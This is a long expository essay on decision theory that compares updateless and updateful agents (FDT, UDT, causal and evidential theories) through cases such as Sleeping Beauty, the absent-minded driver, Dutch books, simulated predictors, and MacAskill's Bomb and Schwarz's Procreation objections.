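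In another example in the thread, which involves no tie, the agent learns whether a variable is 0 or 1 and then performs act 0 or act 1. A predictor who knows her source code but not the variable calculates the probability a that she performs act 1 after learning 0, and the probability b that she performs act 1 after learning 1. Her payoff is a − 100(a − b)².

If she always performs act 0, she gets 0, and if she always performs act 1, she gets 1. If her act depends on what she learns, she gets −99 or −100. Suppose she expects to perform act 0 whatever she learns. Changing her output for only one observation would lower her payoff by about 100 points, so an agent who chooses one output at a time keeps performing act 0. An agent who compares policies switches to act 1 for both observations and gets 1.

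### UDT 1.0 and 1.1

Wei Dai had found the same problem years earlier. In the 2009 version of UDT, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the algorithm S never updates, but it chooses only its output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing a good output for each input would produce a good policy. In 2010 Dai found a counterexample in which two copies of S receive different inputs and have to return different outputs.

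If the first copy already expects the second to return B, it returns A, and the second copy then has a reason to return B. But nothing in the procedure tells either copy what to expect. Dai's repair was UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy. (The first version now goes by UDT1.0.)

The printed FDT formula is close to UDT1.0 with a graph added, and the version in the footnotes is close to UDT1.1. The commenter who described the coloured rooms called the 2017 paper "a downgrade" because Dai had published the fix seven years earlier. Another reader replied that the paper does mention policies in its footnotes.

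Soares also wrote in his reply that he had come to think not updating explains much of what he once credited to choosing policies. An FDT agent refuses blackmail because of the effect refusing has in the world where nobody blackmails her, even though her observations rule that world out. She needs to include that world in her expected utility calculation, but she doesn't need to compare whole policies.

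Counterfactual mugging supports Soares. CDT and EDT agents who don't update on tails but still choose an act rather than a policy refuse to pay. An FDT agent who doesn't update pays, because her output for "tails" is also what Omega predicts if the coin lands heads. Intervening on a function's output changes it everywhere the function runs on that input, and she needs to choose a policy only when her outputs for different inputs must be coordinated.

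Some of the examples at the end of the 2017 paper are of this kind. In one, getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent but takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and skipping a trip is worth $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she will go, because this week's decision is relevantly like next week's, so she should expect to keep going if she goes now. But next week she will have a longer history of observations, and the printed formula gives each history its own node. If she expects to skip the later trips, supposing that she goes this week doesn't change that expectation, so going costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing. She needs the policy version, or a description of her observations that leaves out which week it is. In another example, ten agents can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each wins $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. The same difficulty arises there unless their observations are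 identical. So Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong that choosing policies makes no difference in their paper.

### What the authors and their colleagues meant

Bensinger says in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that FDT's authors meant it to be updateless and neutral between conditioning and intervening. The text supports the first claim, since they plainly state that their agent doesn't condition on observations.

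The paper is much less obviously neutral about conditionals. One section argues against evaluating acts by conditioning on them, and the paper's own formula intervenes instead. The main sign of neutrality is a footnote about "an evidential version of FDT" that some people hope to develop. Its agent would maximise E[V | FDT(P, x) = a], conditioning on the function's output instead of intervening on it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't adopt this version because nobody has defined probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement. Like their own formula, it doesn't condition on the observation, so they left open the type of dependence but not whether the agent updates.

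Demski's view that FDT might or might not be updateless relied on using the name more loosely, for any decision theory in the style of MIRI, the institute where FDT's authors worked. Bensinger thought the term was never meant to include TDT. Demski later explained the appeal of the broader sense: someone could reasonably think that updatelessness is doomed and look for other ways to justify paying Omega, as Demski had at times, and wanting to pay would still set that person apart from most decision theorists. But a theory that updates is not the one in the 2017 paper, even if it is also called FDT.

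Garrabrant's view that the paper is mostly about thinking of oneself as an algorithm fairly describes its emphasis. The paper introduces the difference in how CDT and FDT agents respond to observations in a couple of sentences, but spends whole sections on functions, calculators and predictors, so readers can easily miss that FDT differs from CDT in two ways.

The name has added to the confusion over whether FDT is updateless. One commenter on *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* said FDT was UDT with new branding. Bensinger said the new name was chosen because "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to mean many different things. The authors then presented the theory in terms close to CDT because these were easier to explain. As a result, some people began using "FDT" for the versions of UDT that most resemble CDT, although the name was supposed to cover the whole family.

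### How a critic reads it

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also reads FDT as updateless, though without using the word. Schwarz writes that, under FDT, seeing a million in the transparent box is irrelevant, and what matters is what would be in the box if FDT recommended one act or the other.

But Schwarz complains that the paper switches between two definitions. In some places it evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, and in others by what would happen if the FDT procedure returned that act for a certain input. An ordinary causal theorist can accept the first question and would dispute only the answer. The second question may require an agent to judge an act entirely by scenarios in which she doesn't perform it. For example, an FDT agent favors refusing blackmail because nobody would then blackmail her, which means she would never actually refuse. Schwarz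 recommends dropping the first definition and keeping the second.

Because the agent does not update on the letter, she also considers scenarios in which it never arrives. In those scenarios, her function can return "refuse" for the letter without her ever refusing. If she conditioned on the letter, she would consider only scenarios in which it had come, and in all of those she would perform whatever act her function returned.

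Whether FDT updates affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT as well as to CDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she were maximising some form of expected utility. Schwarz objects that Joyce's theorem requires an act to be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it. In the blackmail case, supposing that FDT returns "refuse" makes it very unlikely that the agent will refuse anybody. Supposing something mathematically false may also leave her with incoherent probabilities. If she updated, the first problem would disappear, but the second would remain because it comes from using logical dependence.

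Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns a different output for one problem should hold its outputs for all other problems fixed. If she doesn't, she might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. With the printed formula she holds the other outputs fixed, which is why agents who use it can press the same button in the red and blue rooms. With the preferred version the question doesn't arise in that form, because she chooses all the outputs together.

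## How do beliefs about one's own location change the verdicts?

An updating agent conditions on what she observes. This is straightforward if she can make each observation only once, because the observation either rules out a possible world or leaves it in. It is harder if the same observation can occur several times in one world, because she forgets the earlier occasions or because a copy of her sees the same thing. Her self-locating beliefs are her credences about which occasion it is, or which person or copy she is. Ordinary conditioning doesn't determine these credences, or whether a world that contains more such occasions has become more likely.

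An updateless agent can ignore these questions because she evaluates policies from a standpoint where she doesn't yet have a location in the problem. An updateful theory needs a rule for forming beliefs about location, and several verdicts in the earlier table depend on which rule it uses.

### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

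Elga answered 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments only a third of the awakenings follow heads. David Lewis answered 1/2, because Beauty already knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, turned the two answers into general rules. Let P(w) be the probability of world w from an outside point of view, and N(w) the number of occasions in w that match what the agent is now experiencing.

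- Halfer rule: credence in w = P(w)
- Thirder rule: credence in w = P(w) × N(w), divided by the sum of P × N over all the worlds

Elga adds that she should divide her credence in a world equally among its matching occasions. A halfer therefore gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings, and a thirder gives 1/3 to each of the three awakenings. If someone tells Beauty that it is Monday, each world has just one matching occasion left, and both rules give heads 1/2. (Lewis himself gave 2/3 in that case.)

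### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) gives an example that shows how these rules affect a choice. A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when she reaches one, she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

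Since she sees the same thing at both, her policy is a single number p, the probability that she continues at an intersection. From the bar where she plans the trip, it is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Never exiting gives only 1, and tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25.

Suppose she adopts p = 2/3 and finds herself at an intersection. She always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so under the thirder rule she is 3/5 confident that she is at the first. The halfer rule adds the 1/3 probability that she exits at the first intersection to half of the 2/3 probability that she continues, so under that rule she is 2/3 confident.

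A causal agent asks what would happen if she exited or continued here, assuming that she follows her plan at the other intersection. If she is at the first intersection and continues, her expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.

| Causal agent, planning p = 2/3 | Exit now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder rule | 2/5 × 4 = 8/5 | 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 |
| Halfer rule | 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 |

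With the thirder rule she is indifferent, so she has no reason to depart from the plan she made at the bar. Decision theorists say she ratifies the plan, meaning that if she expects to follow it, no act looks better to her than the ones it prescribes. With the halfer rule she would rather continue. The only policy she ratifies is then to continue with probability about 0.74, which has a slightly lower expected payoff than the best policy (1.316 instead of 1.333).

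An evidential agent treats the way she chooses now as evidence of how she chooses at the other intersection, so she compares values of p for both at once. With the halfer rule, the three possible journeys keep the probabilities they had from the bar, and she again maximises 4p − 3p² and picks 2/3. With the thirder rule, she gives double weight to the two journeys on which she reaches both intersections. Her estimate becomes

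(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This is highest at p ≈ 0.53, a policy that earns 1.275 on average. She has counted the second intersection twice, once in her beliefs and once by assuming that her present choice determines what she does at both intersections.

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver mixes the two approaches. She keeps her 3/5 belief fixed while reconsidering her policy for both intersections, and decides to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only policy she would not revise this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the plan made at the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they have no firm view about which reasoning at the intersection is right.

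### Betting with Beauty

Philosophers have tried to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they are certain to lose her money.

Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes up, she takes a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way, she loses 5 overall.

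Briggs constructed a second book, in which Beauty wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails on Sunday, and on each awakening loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. This also costs her 5 whatever happens. Everyone regards the Sunday bets as fair, so the waking bets decide who falls into the trap:

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 | −7.5 |
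| Causal thirder | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 | −5 |
| Evidential thirder | −10 | −1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 10 = 0 |

An agent who values a bet at 0 will accept it if the bookie adds a penny. So the causal halfer accepts Hitchcock's Dutch book and the evidential thirder accepts Briggs's, while the causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both.

The evidential agent assumes that she bets the same way on every awakening, so she multiplies the payoff in each world by N(w), the number of awakenings. The thirder multiplies the probability of each world by N(w). Betting well from the Sunday standpoint requires multiplying by N(w) exactly once, but a causal halfer never does so and an evidential thirder does so twice. Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers accept exactly the same bets, and that agents who bet this way are immune to Dutch books.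 Briggs concluded that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

The proof assumes that the agent is certain she bets the same way on all awakenings she can't tell apart, that taking a bet gives her no evidence about what she is betting on, and that the bookie does not deceive her. Joseph Halpern had proposed a Dutch book against thirders that works only if the bookie offers the waking bet on Monday and not on Tuesday. If Beauty knew this, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and decline.

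The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that Beauty's vulnerability to a certain loss doesn't show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer. A halfer who follows causal decision theory can say that no bet she takes causes the others, but this will persuade only people who already accept the causal defence of two-boxing.

### White, black and grey rooms

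Briggs's result also assumes that Beauty sees the same thing every time she wakes. Suppose instead that she finds a piece of paper that is red on one day and blue on the other, and that a second coin decides the order. If she sees red, three worlds remain: heads with red on Monday, and tails with either order. Each contains one awakening with red paper, so the usual version of the halfer rule lowers her credence in heads to 1/3. It would do the same if she saw blue, so an irrelevant detail changes her view of the coin. Briggs counts this against the halfer rule.

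*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) exploits this gap. In its setup, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black, and another determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the Tuesday room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the Tuesday room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

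| Rooms (each with probability 1/4) | Sunday bet | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, then grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, then black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, then white | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, then grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last row. Each of the other three contains exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3. A causal agent values the ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential agent sees no relevant difference between white and black rooms, so she expects to make the same choice in both. The ticket is then worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 to her, so she buys it and is certain to lose.

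The agent could escape by insisting that her choice in a white room is no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer replies that if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of some asymmetry. The evidence doesn't need to be strong, since with these numbers the agent buys the ticket as long as buying it in one room raises the chance that she buys it in the other by more than a third.

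Conitzer regards this as a serious problem for evidential decision theory. But as with XOR blackmail, the loss comes from combining evidential reasoning with updating. In a white room, an evidential agent who updates rules out the world with a black room and then a grey one, which is the only world where betting in a black room costs her money. An updateless evidential agent still counts that world, so she values a policy of buying the ticket in both rooms at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and refuses.

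The loss doesn't depend on forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes for the white rooms and the other for the black ones, and they lose the same 2 if both are evidential agents. Game theorists call forgetting of this kind imperfect recall, and problems that involve it can often be read as problems about several people with shared interests. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an organisation whose members share its interests but can't communicate, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give team games as an example alongside the driver.

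### Why the thirder rule ratifies the best policy

The driver's indifference at p = 2/3 follows from a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, in any problem of this kind, a causal agent with the thirder rule ratifies every ex ante optimal policy. In the proof, an agent raises the chance of some act by a tiny amount wherever she faces the choice. The change in her expected payoff is a sum over occasions, and each occasion contributes the probability of reaching it times the gain from acting differently there alone. The thirder rule weights occasions in proportion to those probabilities.

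In the driver's case, the slope of 4p − 3p² is 4 − 6p. A causal thirder who expects to continue with probability p values continuing over exiting by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

This is the same slope divided by the average number of intersections she reaches. At the top of the curve the slope is zero, so she is indifferent. If the best policy is to perform one act for certain, the slope towards any other act is zero or negative, so she has no reason to switch.

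Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later stated exactly when a causal thirder ratifies a policy, and Cooper and colleagues restate their condition. A causal thirder ratifies a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's value from the prior standpoint. Every best policy meets this condition, but so do some worse policies that small shifts can't improve.

The two coincide in additive games, where the total payoff is the sum of what the agent earns on each occasion, as with Beauty's bets. The prior value of a policy then changes at a constant rate as the policy varies, so a policy that no small change improves is the best one. Conitzer found in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a causal thirder maximises her ex ante payoff in these games and that a causal halfer sometimes doesn't.

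The evidential pairing has a similar limit. An evidential halfer found the driver's best policy directly because the driver makes only one kind of observation. If there are several kinds, and the halfer treats her choice after one as evidence only about choices after the same one, she takes the rest of her policy as given. Two people in red and blue rooms who need to press different buttons can then fail to coordinate. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats both pairings as kinds of equilibrium and alternatives to ex ante optimality.

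### Am I the predictor's simulation?

In the cases so far, the agent's other instances have been herself on another day or a like-minded partner. Newcomb's problem is a similar case if, as in Neal's argument, the predictor simulates the agent and she can't tell whether she is the original. Others, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, have made the same suggestion.

Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the agent once, and she gives a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box physically causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal agent who has updated on everything takes one box. With these stakes, a credence of just over 0.1% in being the simulation is enough for her to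 do so.

Cooper and colleagues show that a less accurate predictor turns the case into Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, filling the box at random on heads and simulating her and acting on the result on tails, so that it is right 75% of the time. Only the tails world contains a second instance of her, so a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation and a halfer assigns 1/4. A causal thirder finds one-boxing better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. The advantage from the prior standpoint is $499,000, and dividing this by the average number of instances (1.5) gives the causal thirder's figure, as the slope argument requires. A causal halfer also takes one box, with an advantage of $249,250.

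The same doubt can reverse the verdict on Transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor simulates her looking at a full box. If she would take both boxes, the predictor leaves the real box empty, so only the simulation ever sees the million. When she sees it, she should therefore conclude that she is the simulation and that leaving the $1,000 would fill the real box. If she would leave the $1,000, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and leaving the $1,000 is again better by $499,500. So taking one box is the only policy she ratifies.

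Counterfactual mugging works the same way. Omega asks for $100 on tails and on heads pays $10,000 if she would have paid. Suppose that on heads Omega finds out by simulating her hearing that the coin landed tails. Each world then contains exactly one occasion on which she hears "tails". In the tails world it is the real request, and in the heads world it is the simulated one. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that heads and tails are still equally likely. Paying gains her original $10,000 if she is the simulation and costs $100 if she isn't:

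0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

This is the same value that paying has from the prior standpoint, but she has reached it by updating and counting only physical causes. She pays because she can no longer infer from hearing "tails" how the real coin landed. She would pay at any credence above 1/101, about 1%, that she is the simulation.

If Omega instead runs the simulation before every toss, there are 1.5 such occasions on average. A thirder then assigns probability 2/3 to being the simulation, whose payment earns $10,000 half the time. The expected gain from paying is therefore 2/3 × $5,000 − 1/3 × $100 = $3,300, which is $4,950 divided by 1.5.

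In XOR blackmail, the choice between the two rules can matter as much as the doubt itself. Suppose the predictor always simulates the homeowner opening the letter, and 1% of houses have termites, which cost $1,000,000.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Evidential halfer | Evidential thirder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the $1,000 | simulated and real letter, loses $1,000 | simulated letter only, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 | −$6,020 |
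| Refuse | simulated letter only, loses nothing | simulated and real letter, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,000 | −$19,802 |

An evidential halfer refuses to pay, as an updateless agent does. Some instance of her opens a letter in every possible world, so opening one rules nothing out, and she still calculates with her prior probabilities. An evidential thirder gives double weight to the worlds with a real letter and pays. The earlier entry for EDT, "pay", therefore assumes that she is either certain she is real or a thirder.

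### Where the match breaks down

A causal thirder may end up with a bad policy even when she would also ratify the best one. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs two simulations and fills the opaque box only if both take one box. An agent who expects to take both boxes reasons that if she is one of the simulations, the other will take both boxes anyway, so her choice doesn't affect whether the box is filled. If she is the original, taking both gains her an extra $1,000. So she ratifies two-boxing and gets $1,000, although she would also ratify one-boxing, which would get her $1,000,000. Her theory doesn't determine which of the two she should expect to do.

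Cooper and colleagues have a richer example. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. A drug makes Theodora decide twice without remembering, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only she does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

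1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Dorothea gets exactly this curve if she imagines that Theodora simulates her three times on each awakening and then, with probability 5/6, does what the majority did, and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six simulations and one original, so a thirder gives 6/7 to being a simulation. The causal thirder then ratifies three policies: always defecting, which is worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability 0.88, worth about 2.19; and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available.

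The argument also requires the simulation to care about the original. A simulated agent never spends the million, so if she wants only money that she herself will spend, nothing she does in the simulation matters to her. She then takes both boxes in case she is real. Cooper and colleagues build the necessary concern into their models by using one utility function wherever the agent is. Cooperation between exact twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma requires similar concern. Even if each twin is unsure which of the two she is, defecting earns her $1,000 more either way, so she cooperates only if she also values the $1,000,000 that cooperating brings the other twin.

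Some predictors don't simulate the agent. If a predictor works from a DNA sample, or from statistics about people of her age and home town, there is no simulation that she might be. But even a small chance of simulation can favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the possible $1,000,000 is so much larger than the guaranteed $1,000. If she thinks it 1% likely that the predictor simulates her, and she is a causal thirder, she finds one-boxing better by about $8,900. If she is certain that nobody is simulating her, self-locating beliefs as ordinarily understood don't change her verdict, and she still refuses to pay Omega.

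Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether she could be something should depend only on how it behaves, and a perfect prediction behaves exactly as she does. They develop this into a theory called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which needs no simulations. It gives the agent some credence in being each part of the world that depends on her policy, with a weight that reflects how fast that part changes as her policy changes. They prove that causal agents with these beliefs ratify every ex ante optimal policy, provided that the dependence is smooth. (By "ex ante optimal" they mean the evidential version, in which the agent conditions on her policy.)

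If the dependence has jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs always leads a causal agent to ratify the best policy. Suppose a predictor fills the box only for people who take one box with a probability of exactly 1/2. That policy is then the best one, but a causal agent ratifies it only if she is exactly indifferent between her two acts. This requires a specific credence that she is part of the prediction. The required credence changes with the amount of money in the box, but her beliefs about where she is shouldn't depend on how much money is at stake.

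Even in the smooth cases, more than one set of beliefs fits the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that is right 75% of the time might simulate the agent half the time and guess otherwise, or it might always simulate her and reverse the result a quarter of the time. A thirder gives 1/3 to being the simulation on the first story and 1/2 on the second, and takes one box on both. If no simulation exists, nothing makes one story true and the other false. The agent picks a story because it reproduces the link between her policy and the forecast, so she has to know that link first. A causal theorist who refuses to count evidential dependence when choosing an act may wonder why she should count it when deciding whether she might be a simulation.

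## Should one decide from the prior at all?

By definition, an updateless agent follows a policy with the highest expected value under the prior, so it is unsurprising that updateless agents do better on average. But someone who has just heard "tails" doesn't receive the average. She knows that paying Omega will cost her $100 and bring her nothing, so anyone who thinks she should pay needs a reason that still applies to her after hearing the result.

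### Acting as one would have committed to act

Nearly everyone agrees that committing in advance is worthwhile. A contract that forces the agent to pay on tails, signed before Omega makes its prediction, is worth $4,950 to her whichever theory she follows. Defenders of updatelessness argue that she shouldn't need the contract. It only makes her hand over $100 after tails, which she can do without it, so if signing is rational, paying should be too. Binding oneself also tends to cost something. Everitt and colleagues charged their causal agent $300,000 for a contract to take one box, and an agent who takes one box without a contract keeps that money.

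But signing the contract leads Omega to make a prediction that earns the agent $10,000 on heads, whereas paying after tails, when no contract exists, earns nothing in the world she now knows she is in. Meacham rejected the Binding Principle because a problem in which an agent can bind herself differs from one in which she can't. For the same reason, it is risky to infer what she should do now from what she would have signed.

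MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a way to accept the contract but reject the payment. "Global" causal decision theory uses expected utility to evaluate everything, including acts, rules and characters. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller's right act is then to keep her $1,000, although the right kind of person for her to be is one who pays. MacAskill sees no contradiction, since a person and an act are different things. But on this view a traveller who has become the right kind of person acts wrongly when she pays at the cash machine, and a traveller who would keep the money probably never gets there.

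So precommitting is good advice for people who have time to prepare and some way to bind themselves to their plan, but Nesov's agent had neither.

### Paying not to know

Updating agents sometimes pay to stay ignorant, which looks irrational when the information is free and true. In the baseball case, an evidential agent expects to lose $7 if she hears the forecasts and win $7 if she doesn't, so she would pay the predictor up to $14 not to tell her. Alice has a similar problem with her High or Low card. Looking and updating costs her 50 cents a game on average, while keeping the card hidden costs her 25 cents if Bob knows that she hasn't looked. She would therefore pay up to 25 cents not to see her own card.

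An updateless agent has no reason to avoid free information, provided that other people respond to what she would do and not to whether she has the information. Any act available to her without the information is still available with it, because she can adopt a policy of doing the same thing whatever she learns. Her best policy with the information is therefore at least as good as her best policy without it.

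Paying to stay ignorant may sometimes be reasonable. Banks buy safes that their own staff can't open at night, so that robbers have no reason to threaten the staff. Alice's ignorance is useful in a similar way because it changes what Bob can infer from a hidden card, and 25 cents may be a fair price for that. Paying is harder to justify in the baseball case, where the announcements don't change any game and nobody acts differently depending on whether she hears them. But only evidential agents pay there, since causal agents ignore the forecasts.

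Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the information argument against both standard theories, think its force depends on how much utility agents get. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they write that if self-blinding helped agents get more utility, "we would plausibly endorse those practices".

### Endorsing one's own theory

Evidential and causal agents sometimes wish they followed a different theory. Updateless agents don't, at least under the assumptions of the proof by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport. But a theory isn't necessarily at fault when its followers wish they followed another. Meacham imagines an agent who has seen a coin land heads and knows that she will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She would now rather always bet on heads than follow EDT, because she will have bad information by then. Someone who values happiness but expects to end up valuing only money will also want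 her later self to follow a different rule.

Both standard theories fail to recommend themselves even to some agents who expect no such changes.

They fail, however, when the agent makes the assessment before she learns anything. After the coin lands tails, an updating agent doesn't want to be someone who pays. She endorses her theory now but wouldn't have endorsed it before she learned the result, and the two sides disagree about which of these assessments counts.

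Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill answers that it depends on what the parent knows. Suppose a predictor who died long ago filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem. A parent who can't see inside them will hope that the daughter takes one box, but a parent who has looked inside will hope that she takes both. Also, no theory recommends itself in every world. MacAskill mentions a world that burns FDT agents at the stake, and Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who offers FDT agents only bad choices. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems unfair, but they admit that they can't define fairness exactly.

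### Bomb

MacAskill's main example raises what an agent loses by being updateless from $100 to her life. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and otherwise left the box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. According to a note, it predicted she would take Right. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor.

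Suppose the predictor forecast what she would do on seeing the bomb, and that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. From the prior standpoint, her two policies are worth:

- Take Left on seeing a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × (−D)
- Take Right on seeing a bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × (−$100), or almost exactly −$100

Left is the better policy unless a death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. Among 10²⁴ agents who would take Left, on average one burns to death and the rest pay nothing, whereas 10²⁴ agents who would take Right lose about $10²⁶ in total, because nearly all of them pay $100. People accept far greater risks of death to save far less money, for instance when they drive across town to a cheaper shop.

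So an updateless agent who sees the bomb takes Left. MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the basic constraint that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. But this principle already assumes that one should decide from the posterior. Anyone who leaves the $1,000 beside a visible million has rejected it, so Bomb involves much higher stakes but no new principle.

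Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than an agent who would take Right. Demski also puts the dispute in terms of game theory. Taking Left is part of the best strategy for the whole game, whereas a player takes Right if she insists on the best move at every point she could reach, however improbable. Because the story mentions the predictor's error rate, Demski thinks we may evaluate the agent by all the outcomes the story allows.

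The comparison with the gambler is helpful but inexact, because a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, while the agent in front of the bomb can still choose.

MacAskill also gives a less extreme example against deciding from the prior. Someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tried both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that she shouldn't choose avocado just because her prior favoured it. Demski replies that the best policy from the prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so deciding from the prior also leads her to order hummus.

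Schwarz gives a version of Bomb with a smaller payment. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer who almost never misjudges people will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Which theories do these cases hit?

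MacAskill presents Bomb as an objection to FDT. An agent can use logical dependence but update on the bomb and hold it fixed while she compares acts. She then pays $100 and lives. She still takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the box is opaque, and she still cooperates with her twin. Updateless EDT agents, who don't use logical dependence, take Left, the box with the bomb.

Other objections in MacAskill's critique do concern logical dependence. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do well by asking people where they come from, without running anything like their decision function. Or suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and vice versa. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the minus sign means there, and MacAskill doubts that any further fact settles the question. Updateless EDT agents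 can ignore both objections because they need only correlations.

Schwarz's Procreation case depends on both features. A woman is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance she wouldn't exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist.

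Suppose a miserable life is worth 40 to her, a happy one 100 and never existing 0. Suppose also that her father would certainly have had her if FDT recommends children, and with 20% probability if it doesn't. If she evaluates the choice as though she didn't know she exists, having children is worth 40 and not having them is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20. Once she takes her existence as given, having children is still worth 40, but not having them is worth 100.

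She has to set aside the fact that she exists and also count her father's choice as depending on hers in order to prefer having children. A causal agent won't count his choice that way, even if she is updateless, because her policy didn't cause his.

| | Bomb | Procreation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Right | no children |
| CDT | Right | no children |
| Updateful FDT | Right | no children |
| Updateless EDT | Left | children |
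| Updateless CDT | Left | no children |
| FDT | Left | children |

Updateless CDT agents take Left only if they settled their policy before the predictor examined them. The entries for updateful FDT also assume that the agent treats what she has seen as fixed. A TDT agent, who recalculates the contents of the box, can't settle on either act in Bomb. While she expects to take Right, she thinks that Left would have been empty if she had chosen it. Once she is sure of taking Left, she concludes from the bomb that the predictor made a mistake, which her choice can't undo.

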